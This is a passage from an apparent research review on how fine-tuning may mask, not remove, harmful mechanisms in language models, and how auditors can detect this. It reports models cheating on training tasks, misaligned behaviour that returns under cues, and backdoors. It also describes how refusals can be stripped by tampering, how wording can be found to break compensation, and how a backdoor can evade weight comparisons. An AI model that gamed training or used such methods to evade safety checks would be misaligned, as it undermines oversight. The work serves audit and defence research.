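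Even so, the edited direction might be carrying the refusal signal again. A layer's output along a direction depends on its weights and on the activations that enter it. A small new set of weights could write a strong signal if it lined up with the activations that harmful requests produce. Glass and colleagues did not test whether the direction still controls refusal after training, though they expect it does not. They also measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, where they had made the edit.

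*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) provides a suitable test. The paper estimates a refusal direction in four models and removes that direction from their activations. Refusal rates fall from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changes nothing. If removing the refusal direction had little effect on Glass and colleagues' retrained models, that would mean refusal had moved to another pathway.

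### Possible routes around the edit

Glass and colleagues did not trace the pathways that restored refusal. The models may have reused circuits they already had, or training may have built new ones. Ordinary gradient descent could produce the same numbers without the dedicated detour that the phrase "working around" suggests. Suppose a refusal score is the sum of 100 components. The first contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, and then an edit sets the first to 0. Further training pushes the sum back towards 1. The loss has the same slope for every component, so gradient descent raises each of them by 0.01. The score recovers completely, but training has reversed only 1% of the edit.

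Real components are not interchangeable in this way, and other experiments show that training can reuse existing components or move a concept to new ones. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), a small model learned to refuse one of its tasks, and activation patching showed that refusal relied on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), experimenters deleted the neurons that responded most to location names in DistilBERT, a small language model. When they retrained the model, neurons in earlier layers took over the concept.

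Training can also make an edit fail without changing the edited layers. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed facts stored in Llama 2 and then trained only the layers they had not edited, so the edited weights stayed the same. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one. With 100 edits, success fell from 96% to 72%, and with 1,000 edits it fell from 100% to 60%.

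But retraining can defeat an edit without cancelling it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the original model outputs Paris as the city where a man worked, the edited model outputs Philadelphia, and the retrained model outputs London. Cancellation would have restored Paris. When an auditor finds that an internal change no longer has its expected effect, the rest of the model may have disrupted that effect without restoring the original computation.

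Refusal in Glass and colleagues' experiment returned towards its original level. The retrained Qwen model differs from the original by a large edit that should stop it refusing, yet it refuses 86% of harmful requests. This resembles a compensated change, but the compensation is incomplete. Also, only the compensation came from training, since researchers made the harmful change by hand.

### Preference training against toxic text

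In older work on toxic language, the harmful mechanism came from the model's original training and fine-tuning supplied whatever held it back. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of continuations, here a non-toxic y₊ and a toxic y₋ for the same prompt, and minimises

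−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, β is a scaling constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the non-toxic continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one. It contains only output probabilities, so any internal change that produces the right ones will do.

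DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Lee and colleagues then looked for the MLP neurons responsible for toxicity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise toxic text. Each MLP neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. Its activation m depends on the product x·k, where x is the residual stream, and the layer writes the sum of every neuron's m times v back to the stream. Lee and colleagues picked out the neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction.

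DPO left these toxic neurons almost unchanged. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The neurons responded less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the region that activates them. When Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO.

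Much of the shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because the activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative output instead of zero. If training moves a value vector by −1 along some direction and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the change adds +0.1 along that direction. Thousands of nearly inactive neurons can together produce a noticeable shift.

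In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. They studied GPT-2 medium again, along with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

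The rest of the effect was spread across the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. These opposing changes partly cancelled within each layer and left a small net reduction. Preference training therefore produces many internal changes that offset one another, although here the cancellation is incomplete and the outputs change.

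Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | Share in the three larger models | Share in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 25–30% | 7% |
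| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further | 20–24% | 39% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises further | 20–25% | 3% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 26–30% | 51% |

In all four groups, a neuron contributes its activation times its value vector, so toxicity falls when a toxic value vector gets a lower activation or an anti-toxic one gets a higher activation. The groups are categories that cover all the combinations, not separate circuits, so every neuron that reduced toxicity must fall into one of them. Yang and colleagues' findings are the sizes of the groups and the effect of patching them. Setting all four groups to their activations after DPO lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. Patching could lower toxicity more than DPO because it left out the neurons whose changes under DPO raised toxicity.

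In both accounts, DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged and spreads its effect over many small changes. They differ on how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from making the toxic neurons less active. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity by making toxic neurons more active, but that increase can outweigh a reduction that came mostly from elsewhere, so their result does not settle the question. Yang and colleagues measured the toxic neurons' contribution directly by patching, and found that even in GPT-2 about three quarters of the effect comes from other neurons.

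Their analysis depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the neurons no longer sorted cleanly into the four groups. They also conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so that small disruptions anywhere in the model might expose them. This is plausible because the changes are distributed, but they did not test such disruptions.

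The difference between the accounts affects what an auditor looks for. If a few toxic neurons mattered most, the auditor could monitor those. In Llama, about 239,000 neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, so there may be no single component that compensates for the toxic neurons. Comparing the models before and after DPO also mostly reveals what counteracts the toxic neurons, because those neurons are nearly identical in both.

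### Training that bypasses and training that removes

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads small changes across the model because its objective penalises departures from the original model. They contrast DPO with earlier fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which had no such penalty and produced changes concentrated in late layers. The original capability survived in both cases, so the penalty may have more effect on where the new changes occur than on whether the old mechanism remains.

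Supervised fine-tuning without a penalty can also leave a mechanism intact for a long time. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. In one setting, where half the rules were dropped, the models soon almost stopped using the dropped rules in their own text, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and predict what came next. The internal representations behind this ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

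The two kinds of forgetting have different causes. Training on the new data directly pushes the model to drop the old outputs, which takes time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The representations decay because random noise in the weight updates accumulates, which takes time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the representations do. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, speeds up the loss of the representations, and a pull towards the original weights delays or prevents it. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation when they trained a model on two languages and fine-tuned it on one. In both settings the fine-tuning data were narrower than the original data, so the results don't show how quickly a mechanism decays when later training still uses it for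 something else.

Work on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget selected information, provides similar evidence. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate unlearning methods leave the information recoverable in intermediate layers even when the model appears from its outputs to have forgotten it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) finds that, in a small artificial network, training the other outputs is enough to weaken a feature, though stronger probes can still detect it. It does not claim that large language models behave the same way.

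Objectives that act on internal representations seem better at removing a mechanism. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used Lee and colleagues' toxicity data. They attached a small classifier to the last transformer block and trained it to tell toxic tokens from non-toxic ones, while training the language model so that the classifier could not tell them apart. A separate term kept the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original. In GPT-2 small, the toxicity score on the toxic examples fell to 0.10, versus 0.15 with DPO. The method made larger and more localised changes to the neurons that encode toxicity, and the models resisted attempts to train them to be toxic again. But if one small classifier at one layer can't detect toxicity, that does not prove the information is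 gone from the whole network.

The type of training does not by itself determine what changes inside a model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All six kept most of the features that crosscoders found in the starting models. Two methods largely preserved the geometry of these features, while DPO rotated many of them. ORPO weakened many features, but it also cut Llama's score on a general conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weakening may be part of general damage. The pattern varied between models, and Sinha and colleagues did no ablations or patching to test which features the models used.

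These results suggest that training is most likely to work around a mechanism when it scores only outputs, stays close to the original weights and stops soon after the behaviour changes. Much everyday fine-tuning fits that description. We can only infer whether it also creates the compensated changes an auditor fears. They would most likely arise in two stages. For example, training on specialist data might make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests, and later safety training might restore the refusals without removing the first change. Glass and colleagues' experiment followed this order, but used a hand-made edit in place of the first stage of training.

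## Can unfamiliar or adversarial inputs break the compensation?

In the invented example of components A and B, an input could break the compensation by separating features that normally occur together, or by pushing a signal beyond the compensator's range. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, experimenters pushed signals beyond the range of most of the compensating units.

The net shift in the harmful logit is 3(s − t), where s and t are the strengths of the features that A and B detect. Suppose that s and t have the same average, the same standard deviation σ, and correlation r. The net shift then averages zero and has standard deviation

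3σ√(2(1 − r)).

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.99 on ordinary prompts, this is about 0.2 logits, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise. On prompts where r falls to 0.5, it is 1.5 logits. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about one such prompt in 44 raises the logit by at least 3, increasing the probability of a harmful answer from 1.8% to 27% or more. An attacker can also search for wording that maximizes s − t.

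How easily an input can stop B from cancelling A depends on what B responds to. The copy suppressor in GPT-2 small responds to what earlier heads write into the residual stream. If B responds to A's output in the same way, whatever activates A also activates B, and an attacker has to overload B or interfere with how it reads that output. If B instead detects a different feature of the text that merely accompanied A's feature during training, rewording the input may be enough. The new wording is useful to an attacker only if it still conveys the dangerous request.

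### A security model that fails on rewritten scripts

A fine-tuned model can beat its base on familiar inputs and do worse on unfamiliar ones. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared how well two models judged whether scripts were malicious: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a related model with extra training on cybersecurity text. On 74 matched pairs of scripts, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama was right 95.3% of the time.

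Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to look different but do the same thing. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts and Llama missed none. The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting, each with only a handful of scripts, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. Foundation-Sec also had its own instruction tuning, which may account for some of the difference.

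In the missed scripts that Fetterman traced, the attention heads that normally carry evidence of malice still responded, but MLP layers then reversed the effect of that evidence on the verdict. In Llama, the same internal signal still indicated malice. So an internal signal can persist after fine-tuning while later components use it differently on inputs outside the training data.

The two models already differed on ordinary scripts, so this isn't a compensated change. Llama's average margin in favour of the right verdict on malicious scripts was 8.15 logits and Foundation-Sec's was 3.75, so comparing logits would have raised a doubt that comparing accuracy did not. An internal test on unmodified scripts also gave a warning, because removing one command's tokens made Llama less confident that a script was malicious and Foundation-Sec more confident. Rewrites of that command did fool Foundation-Sec,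 but the test did not single out the other commands whose rewrites succeeded.

### Conditional misalignment

The most detailed evidence that good behaviour can depend on the prompt comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Three mitigations seem to prevent this:

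- mixing the bad examples with harmless ones
- training on harmless examples afterwards
- changing the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour or excuse it

The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each and used other language models to judge them. They then added cues that resembled the training data or its prompts. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

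| Mitigation | Bad training data | Model | Without cue | With cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix with harmless recipes | Poisonous fish recipes (20% of the mix) | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions | Sea or fishing theme |
| Mix with harmless chat | Insecure code (20% of the mix) | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Request to answer as a Python string |
| Mix with harmless chat | Insecure code (20% of the mix) | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Request to answer as a Python string |
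| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | Insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | Request to answer as a Python string |
| Say the code is for teaching | Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | Statement that the answer is for a class |
| Add an instruction that explains the behaviour | Answers matching Hitler's biography | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% | The same instruction |

The cues brought back more than the behaviour in the training data. A model trained on insecure code gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views when a question asked for a particular format. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment when the prompt mentioned a class, so the cues alone do not explain the effect. It also varies between models, since GPT-4o trained on the teaching data reached only 0.3% misalignment with the same cue.

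The last row is an example of inoculation prompting. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when they deploy the model. The instruction in this case was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in a format from the training data. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

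An auditor would have trouble guessing such cues. In another experiment, eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also misbehaved when given harmless instructions to be honest or truth-seeking. The unmodified model and models trained on secure code did not.

Some training choices reduced the misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers under the original instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Qwen3-32B did not show this benefit. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written-out reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

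These experiments show conditional behaviour, but they don't show that one component was cancelling another, because Dubiński and colleagues tested only what the models wrote. A model trained on mixed data could learn from the start to misbehave only around fish or code. The components responsible would then be inactive on other prompts, and there would be nothing to cancel. If later training had added a compensator, those components would still be active on ordinary prompts, and something else would be counteracting them. Measuring activations could tell these cases apart.

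The row in which harmless training came afterwards is most like a compensated change, and it has the smallest effect. Its 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers out of about 2,400, across three training runs. That was still ten times the rate without the cue, and the unmodified model gave no misaligned answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also describe a larger effect that Anthropic found in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

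### Do circuits carry over to other inputs?

Studies of circuits provide more direct evidence about internal mechanisms. A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for how a model performs a task. If models often switch circuits when the wording changes, a compensator that an auditor has checked on one kind of prompt may not be in the circuit the model uses for another.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created 32 variants of four simple tasks by changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on other variants with everything outside the circuit ablated. They scored each circuit C by

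(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, G is the whole model and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. Qwen's circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

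A circuit can also depend on quirks of the examples used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on many random subsets of the examples and kept only the components that appeared consistently. In image models, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar images. In GPT-2 small, they used up to 80% fewer connections without losing accuracy. The method guarantees that adding, removing or replacing a few examples will not change the circuit, but not that the circuit explains the model's behaviour on a prompt an attacker has chosen.

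Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached an opposing conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with equally common words also produced different circuits that did the same job.

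Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. Ablations showed that copying and recall used different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference. For the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and might have missed smaller ones.

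Rai and colleagues' results agree with this on a similar copying task, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the transfer failures they found came from tasks that involve tracking names or objects in boxes. A model may use the same mechanism for common and rare words but bring in another when the sentence structure changes.

Makou and colleagues' result is evidence that some internal differences are harmless, but both studies compare circuits within one model, not before and after fine-tuning. An auditor who finds different circuits in the base and fine-tuned models should first repeat the search on the base model to see how much circuits vary when the model hasn't changed. The auditor should then test each circuit on the other's inputs, keeping only the connections that the search selected. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the selected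 components, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, which hid differences between circuits.

### What clean samples establish

Auditors usually test behaviour by sampling prompts and counting harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval,

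p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. With 3,000 independent prompts and no failures, the limit is just under 0.1%.

Similar prompts provide less information than varied ones. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), AI agents attempted 114 tasks in 456 runs without breaking a particular rule. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.66%. Counting each task once, because runs of the same task are alike, raises the limit to 2.6%. By the same reasoning, 3,000 prompts written from 50 templates might support a limit closer to 6% than to 0.1%.

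Even a sound upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harmful answers allows 1,000 of them in a million requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing only one or a few answers per prompt can give a false sense of security, because rare unsafe answers are bound to occur in widely used models.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. Clean samples from ordinary traffic, however many, don't bound the success rate of an attacker who chooses the prompt. Suppose the compensator fails to cancel the change on one prompt in 100,000, and the model always gives a harmful answer when this happens. A sample of 3,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of including such a prompt. The overall failure rate is 0.001%, well within the limit, but an attacker who knows the right wording succeeds every time.

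A prompt that has produced one safe answer may still produce a harmful one on another attempt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore proposes using early failures to predict which apparently safe prompts to sample more.

For a single prompt, the difference between the two models can sometimes reveal a rate too low to count directly. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that fine-tuning had made rarer. For each possible next token u, they define

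log p_α(u) = log p_base(u) + α[log p_base(u) − log p_tuned(u)] − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Larger values push further in the direction that fine-tuning moved away from, which should make the suppressed failures common enough to count. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the failure rate at one such value and extrapolated back to the real models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

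An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning added a harmful tendency would amplify the difference in the opposite direction. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a similar amplification to bring out words that a fine-tuned model almost never produces. But if the cancellation is exact on a prompt, there is no difference to amplify. These methods help when the cancellation is slightly incomplete, or when the auditor has already found a prompt that disrupts it.

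### Searching for prompts that separate the models

Finding such a prompt calls for a search. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares models on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts from real conversations, which may not include a rare cue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built diffing agents, language models that write their own prompts to find differences between two other models. An agent starts from a seed prompt and has up to ten turns. On each turn it can send several prompts to both models and get up to five answers from each. It looks for a pattern, tries to refute it with new prompts, and then reports a difference or that it found none.

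Language models give varied answers to the same prompt, so an agent may mistake random variation for a real difference. To measure this risk, the team gave agents two identical models, so any difference they reported had to be false. The team describes the false positive rate as low. This test is necessary, but it measures only false alarms, so an agent that always reported no difference would pass.

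The agents missed some changes in the team's other tests. In one set, the team gave one of two models a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as those mentioning an animal. The agents were better at identifying how the model's behavior had changed than which prompts triggered the change. One instruction applied to prompts with spelling errors, which none of the 50 seed prompts contained. In one example from that test, the agent instead reported an unrelated difference in how the models described themselves. The agents also failed to discover that fine-tuning had taught a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that users were female. They reported other differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting, and those the team checked seemed real. The team attributes the failure to the many side effects of fine-tuning, but similar side effects could also distract agents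 in a real audit.

In the invented example, the foreign-language prompt fails 27% of the time, so an agent that samples five answers per prompt has a 79% chance of seeing a failure. At a failure rate of 4.7%, that chance is only 21%. An auditor with access to the weights can also show the agent the logits, so that it can build on a rewording that makes a harmful answer slightly more likely. If the auditor knows which components are involved, the agent can search for prompts that activate the change strongly and the compensator weakly, or for prompts that activate both as strongly as possible, to test the compensator's range.

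Comparing weights can also help testers choose which inputs to try. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B to behave badly when a prompt contained a secret trigger. When they also penalised differences from the base model on prompts without the trigger, comparing outputs or activations on ordinary text mostly no longer revealed the behaviour. Their best method for comparing weights still ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

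Another of their methods looks for words that the fine-tuned weights have learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the bad behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A suggested word is therefore only a candidate until the auditor has put it in a prompt and compared the models' answers. Someone hiding a backdoor could also defeat the weight comparisons, for instance by reordering the model's hidden units.

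A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of safety if it was likely to find a real problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that some prompt breaks the compensation, and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. If the search would find such a prompt half the time, finding nothing lowers the 20% to 11%. If it would find one only a tenth of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to 18%. The auditor can estimate this success rate by running the search on positive controls, which are models with a known hidden failure, but a search that finds planted failures may still miss an unfamiliar kind. For this reason, some auditors also tamper with a model's internals as a stand-in for prompts they haven't thought of. By contrast, a single prompt that repeatedly draws harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and safe ones from its base is enough to show that the fine-tuning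 was not harmless.

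## Can further training or compression break the compensation?

Unlike prompting, further training and compression change a model's weights, so either can weaken a compensator even on inputs where an auditor saw it work. Companies commonly fine-tune released models on their own data, and many run a compressed copy to save memory.

### What later training does to a cancellation

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data, so it can break a cancellation unless doing so would raise that loss.

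In the invented example, component A adds as to the harmful logit and component B subtracts bt, where a and b both start at 3:

z = −4 + as − bt.

On harmless requests, z can represent the logit of answering instead of refusing. Let g be the slope of the new loss with respect to z, and let η be the learning rate. One training step changes a by −ηgs and b by +ηgt, so the outcome depends on which features appear in the new data.

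A collection of poems contains neither feature, so s and t are zero, a and b stay at 3, and A and B still cancel. Warehouse lists full of chemical names contain B's feature but not A's, so only b changes. If B makes the model refuse to process these lists, a higher z would lower the loss, so g is negative and b falls. As before, with B weaker, the model gives more harmful answers to dangerous requests in ordinary English.

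Chemistry lessons contain both features, and training that rewards answering them raises a and lowers b. This training can shift A and B much faster in the fine-tuned model than in its base, because real components multiply weights together. Suppose b is the product of two weights, k and v. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so one step changes b by about ηgt(k² + v²). That is 6ηgt in the fine-tuned model, where k = v = 1.73, but only 0.02ηgt in a base model with k = v = 0.1. If a and b were single weights, both models would receive the same updates, because they start with the same logit, and no gap would open between them.

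Weight decay can also weaken the compensation. Suppose A's contribution depends on one weight and B's on a product of two. If weight decay shrinks every weight by 10%, A's contribution falls in magnitude from 3 to 2.7 and B's from 3 to 2.43. The harmful logit then rises by 0.27, and the probability goes from 1.8% to 2.3%.

Including refusals in the new data could prevent much of this, because weakening B would then raise the loss. The few refusals in the training data may also explain why fine-tuning restored much of the lost refusal in the weight-editing experiments.

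### Wrapped capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that fine-tuning can leave an old skill intact and make a small addition on top of it, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used tasks simple enough that they knew what the model should compute. In the main task, a small transformer learned mostly to count the letter a in a string, and fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could succeed there by counting a and adding one. Given four a's and nine b's, a model that uses this shortcut answers five.

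Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the middle layers. In a second set of models, whose weights they had compiled from a program, attention stayed on the a's after fine-tuning. It changed only when they used a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut.

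They then trained the fine-tuned models on the old task again. The old skill returned, but more slowly than the "only a few gradient steps" in their abstract suggests. Models that had practised counting b during their original training recovered in about 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely practised it, and so were most likely to rely on a wrapper, needed about 3,000. A comparison model originally trained only to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a.

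The difference was clearer in models that wrote short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After one version of the fine-tuning, 30 steps of this retraining raised the share of stories with a twist from 12% to 56%. The same number of steps raised it from 12% to only 31% in a control model whose original training included no twists. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with 81% against 75%.

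A wrapper resembles a compensator in that both are small additions that suppress an intact mechanism. But a wrapper visibly changes the output, and the mechanism it suppresses comes from the original training, not from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues also revived the old skill by fine-tuning on examples of it. They infer that unrelated fine-tuning could accidentally remove a safety wrapper, but did not test this. Their pruning also differs from ordinary compression because they deliberately chose the neurons whose removal most helped the old task.

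### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Later work has tested fine-tuning on harmless data in real chat models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 openly available models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were this kind of fine-tuning. It scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

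After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average. A version with an added defence called CRL, which trains the model's internal representations, scored 0.26. After fine-tuning on harmful data, both versions averaged 0.85. For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74.

These figures are close to worst cases. For each model and kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations and reported the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. A company that fine-tunes once with standard settings would probably see a smaller effect. The worst case is more useful to an auditor who must account for any harmless fine-tuning by any customer.

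Other studies also find that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the damage sometimes reaches its maximum after only 100 examples. It argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes dangerous requests to a refusal. That would explain why safety training is easy to break and repair.

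In the weight-editing experiments, however, the unedited models refused slightly more often after supervised fine-tuning. This may be because their training data included refusals, or because the experimenters did not search for the most damaging settings.

None of these studies traces the loss of refusals to a failed cancellation. Training might weaken a compensator, but it might equally weaken a refusal mechanism that was never compensating for anything. Comparing the model with its base helps separate these possibilities. In Hossain and colleagues' results, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after harmful tampering, while its base model averaged 0.84. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, however, scored higher than their bases. Refusal rates were similar within the Llama pairs, and the extra harm seemed to come from better-written answers. An auditor who saw only the total score might conclude that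 fine-tuning had weakened refusals when it had mainly improved the writing.

The amount of later training also matters. A tuned version of the Booster defence kept Qwen3-8B's score at 0.07 after a weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. A full-strength attack brought every defended model in the same experiment to at least 0.82. Resistance to a little further training is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand much more.

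*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which an attacker has planted harmful behaviour that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes them on ordinary data.

### How quantisation rounds weights

Quantisation needs no training data and may take only minutes, but it can alter most of the weights in a model. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups and finds the largest absolute value in each. This value sets the spacing between the numbers that the compressed group can store. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, write the spacing, or step, for N bits as

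Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1),

and the rounded weight as

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ).

The computer stores the whole number Round(w/Δ) for each weight w and one value of Δ for the group. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by Δ to get an approximate weight.

If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the rounding step at 4 bits is 0.7/7 = 0.1. Every weight in the group becomes a multiple of 0.1, and anything between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is 0.7/127, about 0.0055. In smaller groups, one large weight makes the step coarser for fewer others. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) uses groups of 64, which raises storage from 4 to 4.25 bits per weight because each group needs its own 16-bit scale. Even so, 4-bit rounding set 16% of the weights to zero.

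Rounding can break a cancellation when one side consists of a few large changes and the other of many small ones. Suppose that eleven weights all start at 0.30 and receive the same input x, and that the model sums the results. Fine-tuning raises one weight to 0.40 and lowers each of the other ten to 0.29. The large change adds 0.10x and the ten small ones subtract 0.10x, so the output stays the same. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 keeps the large change but returns the other ten weights to 0.30, so the output rises by 0.10x.

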